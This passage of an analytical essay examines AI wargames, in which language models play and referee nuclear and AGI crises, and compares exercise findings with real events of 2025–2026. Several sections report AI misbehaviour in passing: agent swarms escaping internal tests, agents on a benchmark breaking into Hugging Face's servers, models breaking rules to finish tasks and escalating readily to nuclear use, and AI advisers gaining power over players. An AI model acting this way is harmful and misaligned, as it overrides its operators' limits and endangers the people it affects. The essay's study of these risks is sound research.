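The game designer who took part suggested giving teams limited supplies of chip factories, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Investors would play as individuals and buy stakes that gave them some control over companies. Spectators could represent the public by voting in elections or founding companies, or individual players could lead the labour movement and the opposition to AI. A player representing the news media could interview the others and write regular reports, so players wouldn't have to rely on the game master for news. These changes would give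 the public ordinary ways to apply pressure, and a coup would be more informative if it still happened.

Repeating a short game would also help. One player felt they learned about as much from 90 minutes of The Endgame as from more than six hours of the AI Futures Project's exercise. This is only one person's impression, and long games leave more room for slow strategies, such as building trust. But if others agree, organisers could replace one long game with four short ones, each run by a different game master. A result that appeared in all four would be less likely to reflect one game master's opinions.

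### Companies rehearse a revolt

AI companies are also preparing for an angry public, though they seem to expect the public to act through Congress. Curi (2026) reported on 9 October, in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. These rehearsals prompted Lawson's criticism of "day after" exercises.

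The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It could begin when a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's internal tests, or when someone finds an unexpected use for a model that is already available. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

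An OpenAI spokesperson said the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of possible scenarios, but does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises but did not mention a revolt, so the evidence that they included one is Curi's reporting from unnamed sources.

It may be hard to tell which company to blame. Curi gives the example of a hacker who allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. According to the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, the hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell the data. If a much larger attack involved several companies' models, voters might not distinguish between them, and a careful company could suffer for another's mistakes.

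The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the November midterm elections, would move fast to shut down AI, but expect them to run into difficulties. Many members of Congress may not understand the technology, and building data centres more slowly could damage a fragile economy. The many open-weight models that people have already downloaded would keep working even if the leading companies closed. One proposal with support from both parties and some of the industry would require a kill switch on advanced AI. Experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems, much as the participants in Robot Insurgency doubted that the United States could shut down its connected machines.

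In Curi's account, the companies test themselves against worst cases but concentrate on educating members of Congress. Executives believe regulation has no chance of passing for now, and they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after the first disaster. A RAND group tries to work out what would be good for the country, whereas executives also have a business to protect, which may affect what they learn. For example, the spread of open-weight models is a real obstacle to controlling AI, but it also gives companies a convenient argument against shutting down their own models.

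An outsider playing Congress could challenge such arguments, but Curi doesn't say whether the companies' exercises include such a player. The companies expect politics to remain fractured, even among Democrats. A Democratic congressional aide was more confident that the parties could work together in a real crisis, and pointed to their cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis. Someone in the aide's position would be useful to invite.

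## Tests of language models as players and referees

Many doubts about exercises concern whether different players would have made the same choices in the same game. Organisers can rarely afford to find out, because human players are slow and expensive. Language models can play a scenario thousands of times, with one condition changed at a time, which is part of the appeal of the AI Futures Project's planned online game.

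League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, make the scientific case for using models. Human players differ in background and in mood on the day, and games push players to act more than real life does. Separating these influences would take more games than even a well-funded programme could run with human players.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which language models play open-ended games. The software comes from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the CIA. Players can try anything, whereas computers used to play mostly games with a fixed list of moves. A model can also write the other characters, the news and the results.

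Repetition only helps if the model behaves like the people it represents. If a model attacks in 80% of games and real officials would attack in 30%, then 10,000 games will give a very precise estimate of the model's rate but still be wrong about the officials. Green's forecasts improved when he combined several role-plays because the groups didn't all make the same mistake, but copies of one model probably would.

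### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with human players by giving the same wargame to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The players advised the US President during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many small boats of China's maritime militia.

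In the first move, each team recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI weapon. In the second, the team had to plan a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, which happened regardless of what the team had recommended. The two moves offered 21 possible actions. Each model played 80 games in each version of the experiment. In each game, it wrote a discussion among six team members and then the team's decisions.

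| | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions chosen about as often as the experts chose them | | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after a calming first move | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The first row probably overstates how well the models match the experts. An action counts as a match if the test found no significant difference, and with only 48 human teams the test could easily miss a moderate one. The newer models also matched the experts less often than GPT-3.5 did. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that a more capable model automatically imitates people better.

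The experts' and models' choices all depended on whether China wanted to escalate, but not on how accurate the AI weapon was. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

Some differences would have been hard to guess. In one version, the researchers left out the President's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. This made GPT-3.5 less likely to fire at the Chinese boats.

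The models were worst at simulating arguments between people. The officials they played made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's decisions. Such a model would be useless for studying RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, where the most interesting result was how participants' beliefs about China and safety divided them.

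Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to write better discussions, and there is some sign of this. In April 2025, Brennan and colleagues gave six human players AI assistants with characters such as "Pacifist" and "Aggressor", and the assistants responded distinctively. Across their experiments, the researchers found that such characters could significantly shape a game and larger models often portrayed them more faithfully. But they didn't compare the assistants with real pacifists, and giving advice in character is easier than imitating six people who disagree.

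Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of current models against experts. In October 2026, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed a tournament between US service members and AI, but a tournament measures skill rather than how closely AI play resembles human play. Greater skill may even make the resemblance weaker. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and argued that models were rapidly approaching expert ability at strategic planning and would one day surpass it. A model that plans better than any official is a poor substitute for an ordinary one unless it can also reproduce the mistakes an ordinary official would make.

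Mather, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, told SIGNAL Media that how well models can replicate an adversary is a much harder question than how well they can replicate one's own side. This caution applies to the agent that played Beijing in CSIS's port exercise.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reported a tournament between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two imaginary nuclear powers through crises such as a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

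In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers to show how extreme each one was. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

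The models escalated readily. According to the summary in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 16 (76%). Strategic attacks themselves were rare. Payne found that threats provoked a stronger response more often than they produced compliance. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

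The models also differed from each other, and a deadline changed how well they did. Without a deadline, Claude won all its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With one, Claude won 33% and GPT-5.2 won 75%. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so these percentages could change a lot with more play. Still, they suggest a risk in automating an exercise like the AI Futures Project's, which has a fixed schedule for superintelligence. "China" might be timid or ruthless depending on which company's model played it and whether the instructions mentioned a time limit.

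Some of the aggression may also come from the design. The instructions described the leader of one of the two countries as tolerant of risk, and every game produced a winner. People did not play the same crises, so the tournament can't show whether they would have been more careful.

### Evidence about models or about people

In War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, nuclear policy researcher Panda and wargaming expert Reddie argued that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error". They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure, not as a search for the best move. Its value lies largely in what it shows about how and why people decide, such as which intelligence report a player ignores or whether a team restrains its most aggressive member. Games between models provide data about models rather than people. Payne's claims are close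 to this. He presents the tournament mainly as a study of "machine psychology", though he also thinks such simulations could be a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

The objection leaves open whether a model can imitate a person. A comparison like the one by Lamparth and colleagues can answer that question for any scenario that people have also played. But if organisers need dozens of human games to check a model, they lose much of the saving from using it. For a crisis that no people have played, they would have to assume that a model that was accurate in other scenarios is accurate in this one too.

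Panda and Reddie also offered an explanation for the escalation. The writing on nuclear strategy that models learn from is mostly about threats and resolve, and says little about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom appear in the training data. Similarly, in an AGI wargame, a model that has read many accounts of the United States and China racing to build superintelligence may replay that story when it plays either country.

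League and Dawson replied in the same magazine in September 2026 with a different explanation. They had expected escalation because of earlier work, including a study of five models that, according to Stanford HAI's summary, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They put two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models set their own aims. The countries carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the countries again avoided war, without any demonstrations. When the designers then gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

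This suggests that models escalate because of the goals a game gives them. But each version had only a few runs, and League and Dawson say they can't distinguish their explanation from the training-data explanation. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, one being that players described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. A researcher could separate these effects by running four versions of one crisis, with and without an explicit goal and with and without a menu. If nuclear use depended on the goal in both formats, the menu could not be the main cause.

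Even that wouldn't rule out the training data as a cause, because a goal might lead to nuclear war only in a model that has learned to pursue goals through threats. Human teams would also need to play the four versions, since a game's objectives may drive people's behavior too, as in Intelligence Rising.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace expert players in matrix games, in which players argue for what their actions should achieve. Human players bring grudges against the facilitator, prefer certain players, and forget things. Real leaders also hold grudges, have favorites, and forget, so these apparent flaws help a game resemble a real conflict.

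Designers can program some of this. Payne's software made old events fade from the models' memory while keeping major betrayals vivid. But as Cohen anticipated, nobody knows enough about what people forget to copy the pattern. This is a good reason to distrust an imitation today, but it doesn't justify "ever", because researchers could measure what players forget and test models against the results.

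### Models as referees

A model can also decide what happens when players act. In The Endgame, one person had to rule on everything quickly, and a model could rule much faster. A few seminars at the US Army War College have used language models to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026). In November 2025, NATO tried models in all aspects of a wargame at once, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). Some practitioners want to keep people in charge of the results. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) would let AI draft rulings but have a person decide.

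The danger is greatest when models both play and referee, because they then decide both what each actor tries and what happens in the game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, names five ways such a game can fail. The examples below are invented interpretations of those names.

| Failure | How it might look in an AGI exercise |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already wanted to nationalise a company cite the game as independent support |
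| Adjudication opacity | The referee rules that a pause has collapsed, and nobody can find out why |
| Role collapse | The models playing China, the company and the White House all begin to reason like the same American analyst |
| Escalation through adjudication | Both sides make cautious moves, but the referee describes them as provocations and a war begins |
| Failure of strategic imagination | Every misaligned AI tries to improve itself, and none refuses, as the human players of the AIs did in one AI Futures Project game |

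Matlin concludes that no wargame using language models should inform planning or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that ordinary benchmarks can't provide one. He thinks open-ended wargames should, for now, be used to stress-test models that might influence real decisions. The audit requirement is stricter than the standard people apply to human facilitators, who seldom have to justify their rulings to anyone outside the exercise.

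Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much the method of refereeing matters. The material was 378 actions from nine games about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scripts determined what the players did. For each action, the player claimed some odds of success, the referee turned them into a target, and a 20-sided die decided. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only who set the target:

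- Under the "rigid" method, a rulebook set it.
- Under the "semi-rigid" method, an AI judge could adjust the rulebook's target.
- Under the "free" method, an AI judge set it alone.
- A panel of four AI judges set it together.

For example, an action with a 60% chance succeeds on a roll of 9 or more. If the judge thinks 50% is fairer, the action needs 11 or more. This changes success to failure on a roll of 9 or 10, but the other 18 rolls give the same result. A judge can therefore change its mind about the odds much more often than the outcome changes.

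The judging method affected the consistency of rulings more than the choice between the two models did. When the same judge ruled on the same actions again, it changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16% under the free one. A game had 42 actions on average, so a free judge would change the outcomes of about six. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 3 percentage points more outcomes than running the same judge twice, but nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

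Totals can hide these reversals. The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the number of successes changed by only 8. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. An AGI exercise might likewise produce a steady share of games in which the AI takes control, even though the treaty or theft that decided any particular game depended on which ruling the judge happened to give.

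Epstein expected a judge tied to a rulebook to be more consistent, so the useful result is the size of the gap. The study doesn't measure whether any ruling was right, and a flawed rulebook can produce the same wrong ruling every time. It also doesn't show that people would referee more consistently. A model can rule on the same action twice without remembering its first ruling, which a human facilitator can't easily do, so the model's inconsistency can at least be observed. Epstein founded The Long Game Project, a wargaming consultancy whose software ran the exercise and which could gain business if AI developers adopt the methods the study recommends.

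### A model in the role of the AI

The evidence so far gives little reason to trust a language model to play a president or a Chinese leader in an AGI exercise. But if games between models are data about models, as Panda and Reddie argue, they could be informative about the AI, the one character that really is a model. Panda and Reddie do not draw this inference themselves, and no experiment has tested it in an AGI exercise.

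League and Dawson come closest. They expect officials to rely increasingly on AI, so they want AI systems in wargames to make the games reflect how decisions will be made. They mean AI as part of a government's decision process, not a misaligned superintelligence with its own plans.

A person who plays the AI can only guess how it would respond to its instructions. A model's responses in that role come from its actual training, and many copies of it can work at once. Cohen objects to models as players because they may break rules to finish a task and can't be trusted to keep a secret. Those are defects in a stand-in for a president, but they are useful in a model playing the AI, because an exercise about AI should let its players encounter them.

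The results depend on the model's instructions, though. A model told to play a misaligned superintelligence mostly shows what it has learned about how such characters behave, perhaps from novels or from *AI 2027*. If the organisers also tell it to put its own survival first, the goal a dice roll gave Adler's AI, the outcome may follow from the goal they chose, as it apparently did for Red. Organisers would learn more by giving the model an ordinary job, such as advising the company's chief executive, and observing what it recommends and what it leaves out.

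In the game that Brennan and colleagues ran, players used their AI assistants often and were generally open to their recommendations. Three-quarters said that an assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Only one player, who had much more experience of writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. In earlier tests, a small model had often leaned towards diplomacy even when its assigned character should not have, so the choice of model can affect which options players see. These findings make the AI advisers' rise to power in the Optimal China game more plausible than if players had ignored their assistants, though they don't show manipulation.

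Today's models may still provide little evidence about a superintelligence, which could have different aims and far greater abilities. They would provide better evidence about the first months of a scenario, when the AI in the game is only somewhat more capable than existing systems. Organisers could also keep the human roles and the crisis the same and use each new generation of models as the adviser. Changes in the advice, and in how often players followed it, would provide some of the feedback over time that Karnofsky hoped to get from repeated nearcasts.

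## How exercise findings compare with events of 2025 and 2026

Real companies and governments have now faced some of the situations that players faced in earlier exercises. Comparing their actions with the players' actions is the closest available test of the exercises against reality, but it is a weak test.

Loose wording makes it hard to compare some findings with events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports in its summary that US technology companies and US leaders often disagree about autonomous weapons but reach agreements over policy or resources. Its fuller account would fit almost any outcome, since it describes companies agreeing to build the weapons in "quite a few games" and sometimes refusing.

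One exception would not refute even a precise finding. Suppose one person takes the summary to mean that 80% of these disputes end in a deal, while a sceptic expects only half of them to. A real dispute that ends without a deal is 2.5 times as likely under the sceptic's view as under the other. Someone who started out undecided between the two views should then give the sceptic's view a probability of about 71%. If a second dispute ended in a deal, that probability would fall to 61%.

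Another problem is that whoever makes the comparison chooses the events after seeing how they turned out. If a worthless finding has a 30% chance of seeming to fit any given news story, someone who looks through ten stories has a 97% chance of finding at least one that seems to fit. A match also means little if most newspaper readers would have predicted the same thing without playing a game.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

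The real dispute most like the games' arguments over autonomous weapons is between the US military and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from an appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department in January 2026 that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

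President Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, described these measures in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and noted that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of the three actions.

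Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but not to punish the company more widely for refusing its terms and criticising its position (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But on 25 September, in a parallel case under a 2018 procurement law, a court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain by two votes to one.

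Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

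So far, this contradicts the finding as summarized. Anthropic and the government did not trade policy or resources for cooperation, and the government tried to penalize Anthropic for refusing. The contradiction is limited, because Anthropic is one company and the dispute was about the use of an existing model, while disputes in the games were usually about whether to develop weapons. A turn in Intelligence Rising also covers two years, so if the two sides settle in 2027, a facilitator would probably remember the episode as a dispute that ended in a deal.

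The design of the game may explain part of the difference. In Intelligence Rising, the US government has perhaps two American companies to bargain with, so it can't easily do without one of them. The real Pentagon could buy AI from several suppliers, which made it easier to break with Anthropic. A version with four or five American companies would show whether government players also become less willing to compromise.

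The facilitators also recall that the US government very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a law that can give federal agencies control over companies' operations when national security requires it. They think companies avoided such drastic action because of how much money and influence the companies had gained by the later turns. Anthropic's influence did not protect it from losing government business, a less drastic measure. Players may try any action, so they could have thought of this too, but it isn't among the patterns the facilitators remember.

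The real government was also less united than a team of two or three players. In May, its lawyers defended the designation in court while officials were working out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi concluded in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026) that the administration was not entirely aligned on the company.

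People at one table would probably settle such a disagreement before announcing their action. The game also simplifies the courts. When a company sues to prevent a takeover, the facilitator can settle the matter with one contest of influence. In practice, Anthropic won in one court and lost in another.

### Disclosing a dangerous discovery

The exercises were better at anticipating disclosure problems. In RAND's European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that governments relied on whatever the developer of a dangerous model chose to tell them. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, two groups of American advisers wanted to avoid panic but never decided what the government should tell people to do.

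Both problems arose in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

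Publishing the details of such a weakness could help attackers, but keeping quiet gives the people who need to replace the vulnerable systems no reason to hurry. The companies disclosed that the weaknesses existed and urged everyone to adopt the newer standards, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They also argued that testing models before release gives defenders time to act, and pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too.

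This compromise did not prevent confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently contradictory warnings. On Monday, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) cited what AI companies had told it privately and urged a faster switch to new encryption, starting at once. Eight technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

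Even cybersecurity experts had trouble judging how serious the danger was. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity companies' shares soared. By Saturday, when the two AI companies published their joint statement, a US official was assuring people they didn't need to hoard food.

The finding about communication matches these events fairly well. Officials and companies had to warn people strongly enough to prompt action without frightening them or helping attackers, and their first attempt went badly. However, people who find software flaws have argued for decades about when to publish them, so this difficulty could have been foreseen without an exercise about AI.

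The finding about dependence on developers also matches events, with one important difference. The government appears to have learned of the weaknesses because the companies told it, and they won't give the dates, so the public can't check how promptly they did so. But the participants in Europe were dealing with a developer that might have wanted to hide bad news, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered theirs. The events therefore confirm that governments depend on developers for this kind of information, but not that developers will withhold it.

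### Whether the joint statement shows that rivals cooperate

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising concluded that cooperation is hard and usually happens only when a government takes control of companies or forms a partnership with them. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, calls a joint statement by two fierce competitors rare. This suggests that such cooperation is not yet normal, although the statement might seem to count against the facilitators' conclusion.

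The statement also required little of either company. Both want the internet to remain secure, and both would have suffered if the public had blamed AI companies for a panic. Neither would have gained much by not cooperating, whereas in the invented example of two countries considering a pause, each could gain by racing while the other kept its promise. The companies promised to restrict access to the findings, tighten security around their most capable models and move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. But neither promised to delay a model or give up a lead over the other, which are the kinds of cooperation that players in Intelligence Rising found difficult.

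The government was also involved throughout. It discussed the timing with both companies, and the White House promoted their statement alongside one by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. This arrangement was much looser than a takeover or a formal partnership, so it doesn't exactly fit the facilitators' description, but it was closer to cooperation arranged through a government than to a private agreement between two rivals. The finding remains unsettled. Two companies agreeing on their own to delay their next models, and then keeping to the agreement, would be a clear counterexample.

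The discoveries offer some support for another pattern in the games, in which rivals reach the same breakthrough at about the same time. The facilitators caused some of these ties by assuming that ideas spread quickly. Two real companies have now separately made similar discoveries within months of each other. They haven't disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses, and a discovery in cryptography is not transformative AI, but the facilitators' assumption now looks a little more reasonable.

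### National blocs

In most games of Intelligence Rising, American companies sided with the US government and Chinese companies with the Chinese government. Events on the American side broadly match this. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Amodei and other technology executives met Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Amodei's company. Six American companies signed a safety accord. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected these calls in the same week, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

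Most observers in 2024 would have expected American companies to be closer to Washington than to Beijing, so this match adds little confidence in the games. The pattern is more specific in one respect: American companies stay in the bloc while bargaining with their government and sometimes defying it. Anthropic fits this well. It refused the Pentagon's terms and sued the government, but later reported its cryptographic discoveries to it. The NSA used those disclosures in its warning, even though it belongs to the department that had excluded Claude. These events provide no evidence for the other half of the pattern, that Chinese companies and their government act almost as one.

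Trump's refusal is also relevant to written scenarios. The deal in *AI 2040* depends on an American government that wants it, and in October 2026 the actual government seemed closer to the unworried one in the Optimal China game. But the deal in the scenario comes in 2029, and a different president will be in office by then.

### Slow and reactive government

Players in government roles usually reacted to the last problem while companies created the next one. The September accord looks like an example. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within about a week, Trump also announced a "Super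 Intelligence Force", which Clayton chairs, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) and Caputo and colleagues report. (Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general.)

Legislation would be a better measure than announcements, because a voluntary accord isn't binding. A month before the November midterm elections, AI executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing for the time being, according to Curi's report on their rehearsals for a public revolt. Their companies have an interest in whether regulation passes, and their expectations don't establish how much Congress had done or how quickly.

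The cryptographic weaknesses are a partial counterexample. The NSA's warning in December was a reaction to the companies' discoveries, but it came before any known attack that used them. The NSA could also recommend an existing remedy, because the government had already standardised new encryption methods to prepare for quantum computers. Those methods rely on different mathematics, so they also avoid the weaknesses that AI has now found. Because the standards helped with a second danger, they were much like the no-regret measures that participants looked for in Robot Insurgency.

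Players had little chance to benefit from such a policy. A player who devoted one of a government's few actions to new encryption would have needed the facilitator to invent a use for it later.

The finding is therefore undecided, and its wording makes it hard to settle. "Slow" could mean slower than the companies, slower than the danger or slower than governments usually are. If facilitators recorded how many turns passed between a problem appearing and a government acting on it, researchers could compare that delay with real ones. They would still have to allow for how little the rules let a government do in a turn.

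### Stolen models

Teams in Intelligence Rising often stole model weights or research secrets, and such thefts are also a concern outside the game. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that participants in a workshop on AI and cybersecurity thought security at leading AI companies was lagging behind the strategic value of their models. They thought many laboratories still protected themselves more like universities or start-ups, which left them open to outside hackers, dishonest employees and undetected thefts.

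However, worries about theft and unproven accusations don't show that a theft took place. Many of the people who worry about stolen weights have the same background as the players who steal them in games, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Without a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, the finding is undecided.

A real theft could stay secret for a long time, whereas a theft in a game comes out in the debrief. A company that discovers a theft may hide it to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency may do so to protect its sources. One confirmed theft would show that the players' idea was realistic, but years without one would be little evidence against it.

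The finding also groups the theft of model weights with the theft of research secrets, which differ greatly in importance. A thief who takes a model's weights can run the model at once, while one who takes a research secret still has to train a model with it. Corporate espionage was common long before AI, so a stolen research secret would be an unremarkable match for the finding. *AI 2027* makes a more specific prediction, that China steals the weights of the leading American model in February 2027.
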